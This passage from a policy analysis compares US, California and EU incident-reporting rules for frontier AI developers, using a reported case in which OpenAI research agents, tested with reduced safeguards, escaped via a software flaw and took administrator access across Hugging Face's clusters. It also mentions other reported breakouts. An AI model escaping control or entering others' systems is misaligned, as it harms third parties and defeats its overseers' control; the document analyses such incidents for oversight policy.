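None of these American texts required a report. Only SB 53 was in force, and Mission Local reports that a California official told a hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold". It is less clear whether EU law required one. The Next Web points out that the EU duties apply to models on the market, and the research model that did most of the damage was never put on the market. But the agents also used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, so the duties might have covered part of the incident.

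If the clock started on 19 or 20 July, OpenAI told the public before any of these deadlines passed. A legal duty would not have sped up that disclosure, but the government would not have had to rely on OpenAI choosing to disclose.

Starting the 72-hour clock on 5 July would have made a much bigger difference, because the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The report might not have prevented the breach, since OpenAI's leaders did not yet understand what was happening and would probably have described little more than an outage and some exposed credentials. But if an official had asked why agents had those credentials, the company might have looked further.

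The hardest question is whether a fact known to one team counts as known to the developer, and the FRONTIER Act does not specify this. An OpenAI team had seen disallowed internet access in late May, more than five weeks before the company opened its July security incident. Whether what the team saw was enough for a reasonable belief in a "loss of control" is debatable, since the bill does not define the term.

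CISA's emphasis on technical specialists is a good starting point. Congress could start the reporting period when anyone responsible for safety, security or model testing learns the relevant facts. This would give developers a strong reason to ensure that these staff pass on what they see. It could be harsh on a company whose employee misjudged an ambiguous log, so the penalty could depend on whether the company had a sensible procedure for raising concerns and followed it.

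The companies' accounts mostly give dates without times, so outsiders cannot calculate an exact 72-hour deadline. Hugging Face said that it had told law enforcement but not when. It is also unclear how complete OpenAI's account is. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has ruled on these claims.

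The case also shows why a first report should include technical traces. When the companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face said its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. If it had reported that name to CISA a few days earlier, officials might have contacted OpenAI before OpenAI found the link itself. That would have been possible only if it had the name by then, and neither company has made clear when Hugging Face found the name. In a Lawfare commentary, Arnold and Llerena also argue that the incident shows the need for better information-sharing requirements.

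### Early notice and finished analysis

The Frontier Model Forum objects that short deadlines assume a finished analysis. OpenAI's statements give this objection some support. In its first account on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described its findings as preliminary and referred to a "pre-release model". A week later it explained that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. It published its analysis of the causes, including how training had probably contributed, on 26 August, more than five weeks after it linked its agents to the breach.

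No developer could have explained all that in 72 hours. If the law required a root cause by then, developers would guess at one, and some would delay deciding that an incident had occurred.

But an office receiving the report could warn others without knowing the root cause. One day after making the connection, OpenAI could name the company affected and one of the two models, and explain that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. It had also told a software vendor about the flaw that the agents used to get out. Hugging Face published a useful account while it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer data.

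AI is also making the early analysis faster. Hugging Face used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder and says this took hours instead of the usual days. The company first had to switch to an open-weight model because the commercial models it tried would not process the attack data.

The Forum's objection therefore supports keeping the first report short, but it is a weak reason to postpone it. Other regulators already separate the first report from later, fuller ones. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. American bank regulators do not prescribe a form for their 36-hour notice, so a bank can telephone or email.

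Two-stage reporting makes developers write more than one report, and officials may overreact to a first account that turns out to be wrong. Developers will also worry that somebody will use mistakes in the first report against them. The FRONTIER Act protects reasonable statements made in good faith, but only in the reports that developers publish about new models. The sponsors could extend that protection to incident reports.

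The bill also does not clearly require developers to follow up on their first report. The Under Secretary's reporting mechanism must let them amend it "as necessary", but a developer could file a short, vague report on time and send nothing more unless the Under Secretary wrote a regulation requiring it. Congress could add CIRCIA's duty to report substantial new information promptly and set a deadline for a fuller report. Thirty days after the first report seems reasonable. OpenAI published its full technical report slightly later than that, but it could have given officials a confidential draft within the 30 days.

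Even 72 hours is too long when an incident is still under way. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's infrastructure to having administrator access across several of its computing clusters. The FRONTIER Act's 24-hour duty would not have applied, because nobody was at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Congress could require an immediate telephone call whenever a model is still running outside its developer's control or has entered someone else's systems. The developer should also have to call the owner of those systems.

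Early notice may also prompt other developers to check their own systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's incident. The publicity may have encouraged them to look or to come forward, though they might have done so anyway.

### What a first AI report can contain

The FRONTIER Act requires only a few facts in an incident report, and a few more would make the report much more useful. The table shows what OpenAI could have reported by 23 July, the latest of the 72-hour deadlines above.

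| Item | What OpenAI could have reported |
|---|---|
| Which trigger applies, and how sure the developer is | Probably loss of control |
| Dates | Suspicious activity detected on 19 July and linked to Hugging Face on 20 July; start date under investigation |
| Models and how the developer was using them | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, in an internal test with reduced safeguards |
| Outside organisations affected, and whether they know | Hugging Face, contacted on 20 July; possibly others |
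| Whether the incident is under control | Test stopped; work using the unreleased model's family reportedly shut down by 23 July |
| What others need to protect themselves | A previously unknown flaw in package-management software; vendor informed |
| Evidence preserved | Files from the outside account that the agents used; the locked-down model weights |
| Open questions and date of the next update | Whether the agents entered other services; why they behaved this way |

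All of this fits on one page, and a security team would need most of it anyway to manage the incident. The root cause, the total damage and the plan to prevent a repeat can wait for the fuller report. Instructions for exploiting the flaw can also wait, because they would be dangerous if the report leaked.

The line on whether the incident is under control is easy to get wrong. OpenAI found another version of the unreleased model's family still in use on 29 July, six days after the family's reported shutdown, and shut it down. A developer that learns it has wrongly told the government an incident is over should have to file a supplement immediately.

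AI developers also need a duty to preserve evidence, which the FRONTIER Act's reporting section does not contain. CIRCIA's list of logs and forensic files is a good start, but an AI incident produces other evidence as well:

- the instructions and tools that the developer gave the model;
- a record of the model's actions and any written reasoning it produced;
- messages between agents;
- the exact version of the model, including its weights.

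Ordinary repairs can destroy some of this evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected software in early July, it also cleared the message board its agents had been using. Nothing suggests that it meant to hide anything, and it later reconstructed much of what had happened. But the people doing the repair did not know they were erasing evidence of a larger problem. A duty to preserve records that began only when they reasonably believed a reportable incident had occurred might not have stopped them. A developer should therefore have to copy the relevant records before it rebuilds any system that a model has tampered with, even if it has not yet decided that the event is reportable.

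CIRCIA's two-year retention period would be a sensible minimum for these records. The period in the EU Code is five years. Keeping a dangerous model's weights is itself risky, so the rule should let developers store them offline or encrypted. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access.

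## Making one report serve several agencies and governments

CIRCIA excuses a company from reporting to CISA if it sends a comparable report to another federal agency, but only once the two agencies have agreed to share reports. No such agreement is publicly known. The FRONTIER Act would instead address overlap by barring states from imposing their own incident reporting duties. If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, that ban would not spare the developer a report to California, because California's law would not require one.

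### The overlap that CIRCIA entered

When Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, it knew it was adding a reporting duty to many existing ones. The law also created the Cyber Incident Reporting Council, chaired by the Department of Homeland Security, to harmonize federal reporting requirements. The department's September 2023 report, based on the council's work, counted 45 federal cyber incident reporting requirements in force, administered by 22 agencies, and seven more that had been proposed.

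The report recommended that agencies adopt three common elements wherever they could:

- **A definition.** A reportable incident would be one that causes a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, disrupts the organisation's operations, exposes the personal information of many people, or could disrupt other critical infrastructure. It would also include an incident still under investigation that could reasonably lead to one of these effects.
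- **A deadline.** The first report would be due 72 hours after the organisation forms a reasonable belief, as under CIRCIA.
- **A form.** Agencies would ask for the same basic facts in the same format, and each could add questions that it needed for its own work.

The department also recommended studying a single portal for all federal reports. It asked Congress to remove legal barriers to harmonization, because an agency cannot adopt a common definition if its own statute requires a different one. CISA, for example, could not adopt the whole model definition because CIRCIA requires an actual impact.

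The council can recommend changes but cannot order an agency to make them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) that the department had not reported by May 2026 on the status of any of the earlier report's eight recommendations. A separate forum of regulators had been inactive since late 2024. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which leads federal work on harmonization, did not answer GAO's questions.

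In June 2026, GAO found 48 federal regulations, issued by 27 agencies, that required private companies to report cyber incidents. Fifteen applied to financial services and 11 to transport. These figures do not show how much the overlap has grown since 2023, because GAO and the department counted differently. The figures also show little about the burden on any one company. GAO called regulations that required the same type of report "potentially duplicative", but it did not work out how many of the 15 financial regulations a typical bank has to follow.

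Agencies are still adding requirements. In June 2026, the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules for undersea cables that include an incident reporting standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* uses CISA's proposal and a proposal for pipeline, rail and bus operators to illustrate how hard it has become to harmonize requirements.

### Investors, defence contracts and CISA

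The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) four-business-day rule for public companies covers material incidents, meaning those important to investors. Companies file the disclosure on a public form, whereas a report to CISA is confidential. A company may therefore be describing an attack to the public, including the attacker, while still trying to stop it. The Attorney General can delay the disclosure only if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

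In November 2023 a ransomware gang tried to exploit the SEC's disclosure rule by complaining to the agency that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the gang's attack. The rule's deadline had not yet taken effect.

Five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind the requirement. They repeated the request in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), and asked the SEC to narrow the rule substantially if it would not rescind it, according to a summary on freewritings.law. The signers included Todd Klessman, who led the CIRCIA rulemaking at CISA before joining SIFMA, a securities industry association, in January (GARP, 2026).

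The SEC rule still appears to be in force. The commission is revising its disclosure requirements, but the proposal it published on 13 November concerns executive pay, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). Even if the SEC rescinded the cyber rule, more general securities law might still require a company to tell investors about a serious incident.

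The defence rule conflicts with CIRCIA less directly. Both set a 72-hour deadline, although the clock starts differently. The defence rule requires contractors that handle sensitive defence information to report potentially harmful effects as well as actual ones. The report goes to the Department of Defense and includes details that CISA does not need, such as contract numbers. A contractor hit by ransomware could therefore have to prepare two reports containing much of the same information in the same three days.

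This rule is also still in force, and the government is preparing a similar one for contractors that work for civilian agencies. Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that lawyers expect the final version of the civilian rule between the end of 2026 and the end of President Trump's term. An earlier draft gave contractors eight hours to report incidents, including suspected ones. The current proposal allows 72 hours, which the government chose to match CIRCIA.

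The Aerospace Industries Association asked for a 30-day deadline instead of the new 72-hour one. The US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the change from eight hours to 72, but objected that contractors would apparently still have to report to a different contact at each agency rather than to a single hub.

### How the substantially similar exception works

CIRCIA's main remedy for duplicate reports is the substantially similar exception. It applies only if a law, regulation or contract already requires the company to report to another federal agency, so a voluntary report does not count, and neither does a report to a state. Under the 2024 proposal, four further conditions have to be met:

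1. **Comparable content.** The other report must contain substantially the same information. CISA would compare the questions on the two forms and decide whether the answers serve the same purpose, even if the wording differs.
2. **Comparable timing.** The other agency must receive the report early enough to pass it to CISA before CISA's own deadline.
3. **An agreement.** CISA and the other agency must have agreed in writing that the agency's reports can stand in for CISA's. CISA would publish each agreement.
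4. **A working data link.** The agencies must have a mechanism in place for sending the reports.

Two agencies with identical deadlines may need an automatic link to meet the condition on timing. If a defence contractor used its full 72 hours to report to the Department of Defense, CISA's deadline could expire at the same moment, so the department would have to forward the report instantly. An agreement to forward reports within a day would not be enough.

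The company also has to check that an agreement covers both it and the report it wants to skip. It would still have to preserve evidence as if it had reported to CISA. If the agreement ended, the company would have to start reporting to CISA again.

The defence rule looks like a good candidate for an agreement because its deadline and much of its content are already close to CISA's. The SEC rule is a poor candidate because a public filing does not have to include the technical details that CISA wants, and it may arrive several days after CISA's deadline. Public companies will probably have to file with both agencies.

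CISA announced no agreements when it published the proposal, and none has become public since. For financial firms, the proposal committed CISA only to exploring how a single report might satisfy several regulators. Agreements are difficult to finish while CISA's own list of questions may still change, so the delay to the rule has probably delayed them too. But the reporting duty could start before any agreement was ready, and every covered entity would then have to report to CISA as well as to its existing regulators.

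CIRCIA also requires federal agencies that receive cyber incident reports to send them to CISA within 24 hours. The company must still file its own report with CISA unless the exception applies.

### What companies and the White House expect

GAO held a panel on 16 July 2026 with two representatives each from energy, financial services and healthcare. According to Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that works with utilities, most of the six named either CISA's proposal or the SEC's rule as conflicting with their own sector's requirements. Electricity, gas, oil and water groups had made similar complaints at CISA's town halls the month before.

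Six people from trade associations and companies cannot represent three sectors, and GAO did not claim they did. Some of their examples also need careful reading. For instance, a few financial participants described a single incident that would require reports to the credit union regulator, CISA and the SEC. Credit unions belong to their members and do not normally have public shareholders, so this example probably combines different firms' reporting duties.

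The electricity industry is a better-documented example. Utilities report certain incidents to the Department of Energy on one form, and others under a standard set by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The thresholds differ, but NERC lets utilities use the Department of Energy's form for both kinds of report. Regulators can therefore share a form without first agreeing on which incidents are reportable, which is usually harder.

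Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was more optimistic, saying in late September 2026 that the final rule would harmonize incident reporting, according to Federal News Network. Outsiders cannot check this until CISA publishes the text. CISA may have helped by shortening its form or borrowing definitions from other regulators, but it cannot use its rule to change what the SEC or the Department of Defense requires. A notice from Wiley Rein, *GAO Confirms Cyber Reporting Burdens as CIRCIA Rules Loom*, points out that Congress did not order agencies to remove any existing requirements when it passed CIRCIA.

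The best argument for Cairncross's view is that other agencies may copy CISA. The civilian contracting rule is the clearest case, since its drafters lengthened the reporting deadline from eight hours to 72 before CISA had finished its own rule. Participants in a September 2025 GAO panel said that the expected CIRCIA regulation could help streamline others. But the Chamber of Commerce's objection shows the limit of this approach, since a company must still send each report separately even if aligned deadlines make it easier to prepare several at once.

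Past experience suggests that aligning agencies' requirements takes years, even when someone is tracking progress. GAO found in 2020 that between 49% and 79% of the cybersecurity requirements that selected federal agencies imposed on state governments had conflicting parameters. It made 12 recommendations, and told Congress that the agencies had carried out eight of them by June 2024.

### How the FRONTIER Act treats the states

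CIRCIA leaves state reporting laws in place and is meant to coordinate reporting across federal agencies. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would displace state incident reporting duties, but it has no provision for sharing reports with CISA or the SEC, or for letting a report to one federal agency satisfy another's requirements.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is broader than the federal reporting duty that would replace the state laws. The Act requires reports only from frontier developers and only for four kinds of incident. The clause protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, including companies far below the computing threshold. It also covers events such as the "material failure of a safety mitigation", which developers would not have to report to the federal government unless they met one of the four definitions. States could not require reports of near misses, even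 though the Act would not require them either.

Several kinds of state law would remain in force, including laws that do not target AI developers. For example, every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, and an AI developer would still have to comply. States could also keep regulating organisations that use AI systems, as long as they did not impose training or release duties on developers.

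In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers for violating the federal duty. This could be an improvement for California, because its attorney general would learn about thefts of model weights that developers do not have to report under SB 53.

This arrangement has two weaknesses. First, attorneys general would opt in "pursuant to" regulations that the Under Secretary may write but does not have to. Without those regulations, states could plausibly end up with neither their own reports nor the federal ones, and with no power to enforce the federal duty. Second, the bill gives reports only to attorneys general, whose main job is to bring cases. California's reports currently go to its Office of Emergency Services, which is better placed to respond to a continuing incident, and it is unclear under the bill whether the attorney general could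 pass the federal reports on.

### California's alternative and Europe's separate duty

SB 53 has its own way to avoid duplicate reports. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to reduce catastrophic risk and has incident reporting standards at least as strict as California's, even if it doesn't require reports to California. A developer that tells the office it intends to comply with SB 53 by following the designated federal standard meets California's reporting requirement as long as it follows that standard. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks California law, and the state can still seek a penalty.

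This is simpler than CIRCIA's exception because it needs no agreement between governments and no data link. California can act alone, and it can withdraw the designation if the federal standard becomes weaker. But California might no longer receive any reports, so it would have to rely on federal officials or the developer to tell it what happened.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty would probably qualify. Its triggers are broader than California's and its ordinary deadline is much shorter. CIRCIA would probably not qualify, because it covers cyber incidents and was not written to address catastrophic risk from AI.

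If the FRONTIER Act displaced SB 53's reporting duty, California would have no reporting duty left to waive. But if a court decided that the ban on "new" obligations spared existing state laws, California could use the designation process to decide when the federal system was good enough to replace its own.

In the EU, a developer that offers one of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and sometimes to national authorities, whatever American law requires. Congress cannot make the Commission accept a report on an American form, though the Commission could choose to. American drafters should therefore aim for a form that a developer can also send to Brussels without rewriting it.

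The EU is also trying to reduce overlap among its own laws. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single portal for reports under several cybersecurity and data protection laws. Each law would keep its own reporting duty, but a company could send the information once and the portal would pass it to the right authorities. This would avoid CIRCIA's problem of deciding whether two reports are similar enough for one to replace the other.

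### One theft of model weights, counted

Suppose a developer based in California is listed on an American stock exchange and sells its most capable model in Europe. On the morning of Monday 1 March 2027, its security team finds that an intruder has copied the model's weights. Nobody has been hurt. The developer decides the theft is material to investors.

The table counts the first report to each of five authorities. "Present law" means the law as it stood in late 2026, before the CIRCIA rule took effect. The other columns assume that CISA's rule matches the 2024 proposal and that the FRONTIER Act passes as introduced, with its reporting mechanism open.

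| Authority | Present law | With the CIRCIA rule | With the CIRCIA rule and the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Department of Commerce | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SEC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| California | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EU AI Office | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **2** | **3** | **4** |

If the FRONTIER Act took effect before the CIRCIA rule, the total would be three.

Companies do not currently have to report the theft confidentially to any American government office. The only report the United States requires is a public filing for investors, and a private company would not have to make one. The additional reports to Commerce and CISA would fill this gap.

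Requiring both reports is harder to justify. The developer would have to report the same intruder to CISA and Commerce by Thursday morning, under almost the same legal standard. As the FRONTIER Act stands, its report could not easily replace CISA's. The Act requires only a few basic facts, so its report would fail the test for comparable content unless the Under Secretary required more by regulation. The two agencies would also need an agreement and a way to share reports almost instantly.

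If the stolen model later contributes to somebody's injury, the developer would have to report to California and to New York, whose amended law will be in force by then. That would bring the total to four reports under present law plus New York's, or five with the CIRCIA rule. Adding the FRONTIER Act would bring it back to four, because one report to Commerce would replace the two to the states. Illinois's law might require another report, which the bill would remove.

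Preemption therefore saves more reports as more states pass laws and as those laws cover more incidents. In 2026 it would save very few.

These totals leave out later updates, which could easily outnumber the first reports, and any reports required because of the developer's other business. For example, if the intruder had reached sensitive defence information on the same network, the developer would also have to report to the Department of Defense.

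### One federal channel or several

The case for a single federal channel rests partly on what happened in cybersecurity. Each agency had reasons to write its own reporting rule, and there were dozens of rules by the time Congress tried to coordinate them. Few agencies now want to change their rules, because their staff, forms and legal definitions depend on them. Only three states have frontier AI reporting laws, so the same problem is much easier to prevent now than it will be after twenty more states pass their own.

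A federal office could also handle some incidents better than state offices could. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model, federal officials could compare the developer's account with classified information, which most state offices cannot see. Reporting to one federal office instead of many states would create fewer copies of the technical details for an intruder to steal, and the developer would have fewer officials to brief while responding to the incident.

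The main argument for keeping the state channels is that the federal one might take a long time to start working. The preemption clause has no delayed start date, so it would normally take effect on enactment. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 July 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 28 December to open the reporting mechanism. Even if that deadline were met, developers might have no state reporting duty and no way to send the federal report for almost six months. CISA had much longer to prepare and still fell well behind schedule.

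The burden of keeping state reports is also small for now. A handful of developers would send short reports about rare events, and California requires little more than the date of the incident and an explanation of why it qualifies. The objection that forms distract staff during an attack is much weaker when the second form is a page long and due 15 days later.

State enforcement can matter too, since California sued OpenAI without waiting for federal action. If the federal office is short of staff or reluctant to confront a large company, another recipient may still act on the report.

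But the existing state channels would catch fewer incidents than this argument implies. They would miss the theft in the example, and California's missed the Hugging Face incident. Much of what states would lose under the FRONTIER Act is the ability to write better laws later, which is still a significant loss if the federal duty turns out to be too narrow.

On balance, one federal channel is the right destination, but Congress should not switch off the state duties before it works. A simple delay of a year or two would be a poor solution because the date might arrive before the federal office was ready, as CIRCIA's deadlines did. Preemption of state reporting duties should instead start when an official outside the Under Secretary's office, such as the department's inspector general, certifies that:

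- developers can submit reports and receive confirmation at any hour;
- the regulations that let attorneys general opt in are in force;
- the office has sent test reports to the states that opted in, and they arrived within 24 hours.

Developers would object that this leaves them with duplicate duties for an uncertain period. Congress could limit the duplication by requiring states to accept a copy of the federal report in the meantime. Developers would then write one report and send it to several recipients, and states would keep their access to reports and their power to enforce.

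The sponsors should also narrow the preemption clause to the developers and incidents that the federal duty covers. A state could then require near-miss reports until Congress required them itself. This would allow some differences between states, but only where there was no federal report to duplicate.

Congress could let developers satisfy their reporting duties to both Commerce and CISA by submitting one report through a shared portal, without waiting for the agencies to negotiate an agreement. The report would have a common first page and additional questions for each agency. A theft of weights would go to both agencies, while a loss of control that involved no cyber incident would go only to Commerce. The developer's legal duty would end when the portal accepted the report, so the developer would not be responsible for delays in passing it between the agencies.

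## Protecting reports and compelling the missing ones

CIRCIA gives strong legal protection to companies that report incidents and sets no fine for reporting late. Those terms suit the victim of a crime better than an AI developer whose own model may have harmed someone. The FRONTIER Act does nearly the opposite, with penalties of up to $1 million a day and very little protection for incident reports.

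### What a company gets for reporting

The table summarises CIRCIA's main statutory protections, from the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*.

| Protection | What it does | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Public records | Nobody can obtain the report under federal, state or local public-records laws | CISA can share what it learns if it hides the victim's identity |
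| Privilege | A company that sends CISA legally privileged material or trade secrets keeps its existing rights over them | It gains no new privilege |
| Use by regulators | No government can regulate or punish the company using information it obtained solely through the report | Regulators can act on the same facts from another source |
| Lawsuits | Nobody can sue the company for submitting the report | People can still sue over the incident itself |
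| Evidence | No court or regulator can use the report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence | Logs, emails and other records remain available |

Suppose a hospital tells CISA that an intruder stole patient records through a flaw the hospital had left unrepaired for six months. Patients who sue cannot get the report, but they can still seek evidence of negligence by demanding the hospital's repair records and questioning its engineers under oath.

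Government officials can use a report only for listed purposes, such as defending against cyberattacks, responding to specific threats of death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting crimes that arise from the incident. Reports can also inform general cybersecurity regulations.

The word "solely" weakens the limit on regulators. In its 2024 proposal, CISA said the limit does not cover a report that another agency collects under its own authority, even if that agency later shares it with CISA. A company that uses the substantially similar exception to avoid filing a second report therefore gives up this protection.

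### From suspicion to a court order

If news coverage or information the government already holds leads CISA to suspect that a company has failed to report, the agency can request information from the company. The company has 72 hours to answer, after which CISA's director can issue a subpoena, a power the statute forbids delegating. If the company disobeys the subpoena, the director can refer the case to the Attorney General, who can sue in a federal district court. A judge can punish a refusal to comply as contempt.

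Under the 2024 proposal, CISA could also send a request when a report is incomplete or a supplemental report is missing. The company could not appeal the request, but it would have seven days to ask the director to withdraw a subpoena, for example on the grounds that it is not a covered entity.

An answer to the initial request gets the same protections as an ordinary report, but an answer to a subpoena does not. The statute lets CISA's director pass subpoenaed facts to prosecutors or federal regulators, who can use them against the company. CISA proposed to go further and remove all of CIRCIA's protections from subpoenaed answers, hoping companies would cooperate sooner.

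Under the proposal, CISA would also refer serious cases involving government contractors to the official who can bar them from federal work. Anyone who knowingly lies in a report could face up to five years in prison, though a company that corrects an honest mistake would not be at risk. State and local governments are exempt from the whole enforcement sequence.

None of these steps penalises a company for reporting late. A company could hide an incident for six months, answer CISA's request within 72 hours, and receive the same protections as one that had reported on time. A company that didn't fear losing federal contracts would have little reason under CIRCIA to report before CISA asked.

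### The dispute over fines

Congress chose subpoenas over the objections of the officials who would have to use them. Nextgov's *Leading Cyber Officials Favor Fines Over Subpoenas to Enforce Incident Reporting* (2021) covers a Senate hearing that September, where Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said a subpoena was "not an agile enough mechanism" for warning other potential victims. The National Cyber Director and the government's chief information security officer agreed. A rival bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, relied mainly on fines.

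Industry witnesses had taken the other side at a House hearing three weeks earlier. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a telecommunications trade association, preferred subpoenas to fines and said the law should protect companies that had been attacked, according to SIFMA's *House Homeland Cybersecurity Hearing*. Fining a company that criminals have just attacked can seem unfair, especially when it could not tell whether the attack was serious enough to report. Fines could also make CISA look like a regulator to companies whose voluntary help it needs.

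Easterly later softened her position. In Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Resists Regulator Role as Bills Aim to Expand Power*, she called subpoenas "a very useful tool" but still wanted something with "greater teeth". In the same article, former CISA official Bryan Ware argued that the government needed enforcement tools after years of lax voluntary reporting.

Easterly was right that subpoenas are slow. Under the proposed procedure, a company could wait out the 72 hours and then spend seven days contesting the subpoena, so ten days could pass before CISA asked the Justice Department for help. By comparison, OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems.

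But a fine would not produce information quickly either, because the government has to prove a violation before it can collect. Its main value is that it gives companies a reason to report on time. Nobody can yet say whether CIRCIA needs a fine, since the reporting duty has not started. A fine only for companies that knowingly conceal an incident would remove the advantage of waiting for CISA's request without punishing those that misjudged a difficult case.

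### When the reporting company may be at fault

American law already treats victims and product makers differently in some industries. When a hospital reports that a medical device may have killed a patient, the patient's family generally cannot use the report as evidence in a lawsuit. Congress did not give the device's manufacturer the same protection, though under federal rules a manufacturer's report is not necessarily an admission of fault. Carmakers can face large penalties if they report safety defects late. In 2014 General Motors paid $35 million, then the legal maximum, for being late to report a faulty ignition switch it had known about for years.

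CIRCIA's protections fit an AI developer well when somebody steals its model, but a developer whose model escapes from a test and damages a hospital's network is in a position closer to the device manufacturer's.

The argument for protecting developers even when they are at fault is that they have more to lose by reporting. A developer that expects its report to be the main evidence against it in a lawsuit will have lawyers write the report, and they will include as little as the law allows. It may also decide that a borderline event was not a critical safety incident. The office would then learn less about the incidents that other developers most need to hear about.

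The opposing argument is that the threat of liability encourages developers to prevent incidents. Broad protection could also leave injured people without a remedy. A hospital's patients usually learn about a data breach because other laws require the hospital to tell them. Someone hurt by an AI system may never learn that a model was involved, and the only clear account may be in a confidential government file.

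A simplified example shows how protection, penalties and the chance of discovery interact. Suppose a developer's model has caused $200 million in harm, but nobody outside the company knows the model was responsible. The developer would have to pay for the harm if the victims learned of its role. If it stays silent, it pays nothing unless somebody finds out, in which case it pays the $200 million plus a penalty.

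Without protection, a report leads victims to the developer, so reporting costs the developer $200 million. With strong protection, some victims never connect their harm to the developer, and the cost falls to perhaps $50 million. The table shows how large the penalty for not reporting must be before reporting becomes cheaper than silence.

| | 10% chance of discovery | 50% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
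| No protection | $1.8 billion | $200 million |
| Strong protection | $300 million | No penalty needed |

At $1 million a day, a developer would have to stay silent for almost five years before its maximum penalty reached $1.8 billion. Real developers also care about their reputations and avoiding harm, so many would report anyway. But the example suggests that daily fines alone will not work well when discovery is unlikely. Raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 50% does more than strong protection and takes nothing from victims. The protection saves the developer $150 million only because injured people go uncompensated.

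Congress could try to give full protection when the developer is a victim and less when its model caused the incident, but many incidents involve both. A thief may succeed because the developer ignored its own security rules, and nobody may know that when the first report is due.

It would be better to choose the protections one by one. Exempting reports from public-records laws and preserving privilege does relatively little harm to injured people, so an AI statute should do both. Keeping the report out of civil trials is also reasonable if the logs, test results and internal messages remain available. The developer should lose that protection if it lies.

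CIRCIA's limit on regulators would work poorly for AI incident reporting because the Under Secretary would regulate frontier developers, whereas CISA mostly does not regulate the companies that report to it. An official who learned from a report that a model was dangerous would need to be able to act. Congress could instead waive penalties for less serious events that a developer reports promptly. Similarly, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the event was an accident or a crime.

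Congress should also require a developer that knows its model has seriously harmed someone to notify that person. The developer could delay the notice until it would no longer help an attacker or endanger anyone else. Developers would rightly object that this brings back much of the liability that discourages reporting. But without notice, the government would be getting its information by leaving injured people less able to seek compensation.

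### What the AI texts protect

The table compares the main protections and powers. The CIRCIA column describes the statute.

| | CIRCIA | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt from public-records laws | Yes | No specific exemption for incident reports | Yes | Yes |
| Preserves privilege | Yes | No provision | Yes | No provision |
| Limits use by regulators | Yes | No | Yes, with exceptions | No |
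| Keeps the report out of court | Yes | No | Yes, in cases against the developer | No |
| Power to demand more information | Request, then subpoena | Indirect, and only for the largest developers | Subpoena and inspection | None of its own |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | None | $1 million a day | $2 million a day | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| Protects whistleblowers | No | No | No | Yes |

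The FRONTIER Act treats incident reports as confidential. The Under Secretary would have to protect them from unauthorised access and show them only to staff who need to see them. But the bill's exemption from the federal Freedom of Information Act covers only independent verification organisations' assessments of very large developers. A general exemption for confidential business information might still block a request for an incident report, but the developer could not be sure of that when it filed. The sponsors could remove this doubt by adding one sentence to the bill.

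The bill also does not keep incident reports out of court. An injured person who sued a developer under state law could ask for its report. That helps the person suing, but it is likely to make developers less frank in their reports.

In one respect, Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act protects developers more than CIRCIA protects companies. CIRCIA restricts the use of information that a government obtains "solely" through a report. Moran's bill restricts the use of any information in a report and preserves liability only where someone can prove it with information "obtained independently of the report". If the Secretary read a report and then demanded the developer's logs, the developer could argue that the Secretary had not obtained them independently, because the report had led the Secretary to them. Congress should state that records that exist for reasons other than the report always count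 as independent.

The bill's ban on using reports to "regulate" a developer could also block rules prompted by an incident. CISA can use one company's report to improve a rule that covers thousands of others. But there are only a handful of AI developers, so almost any rule that responds to an incident will also regulate the company that reported it. The bill lets agencies use reports to prevent risks to public safety, which may be enough to permit such a rule, but the sponsor should make that permission explicit.

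Anonymity is also harder to provide for AI developers. CISA can describe an attack on "a regional hospital" without identifying the victim, but a warning about an unreleased model that broke out of a particular kind of test could identify its developer. The Under Secretary may sometimes have to choose between a vague warning and one that exposes the developer, and the bill gives no guidance on whether to favor detail or anonymity.

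### Whether the Under Secretary could ask for more

Critics of the FRONTIER Act say it gives the receiving office no power to demand further information, which is correct for most developers. The bill contains no subpoena power and no equivalent of CISA's request for information. If a developer with $2 billion in funding and little revenue reported a theft in three vague sentences, the Under Secretary could ask for details, but the developer could refuse.

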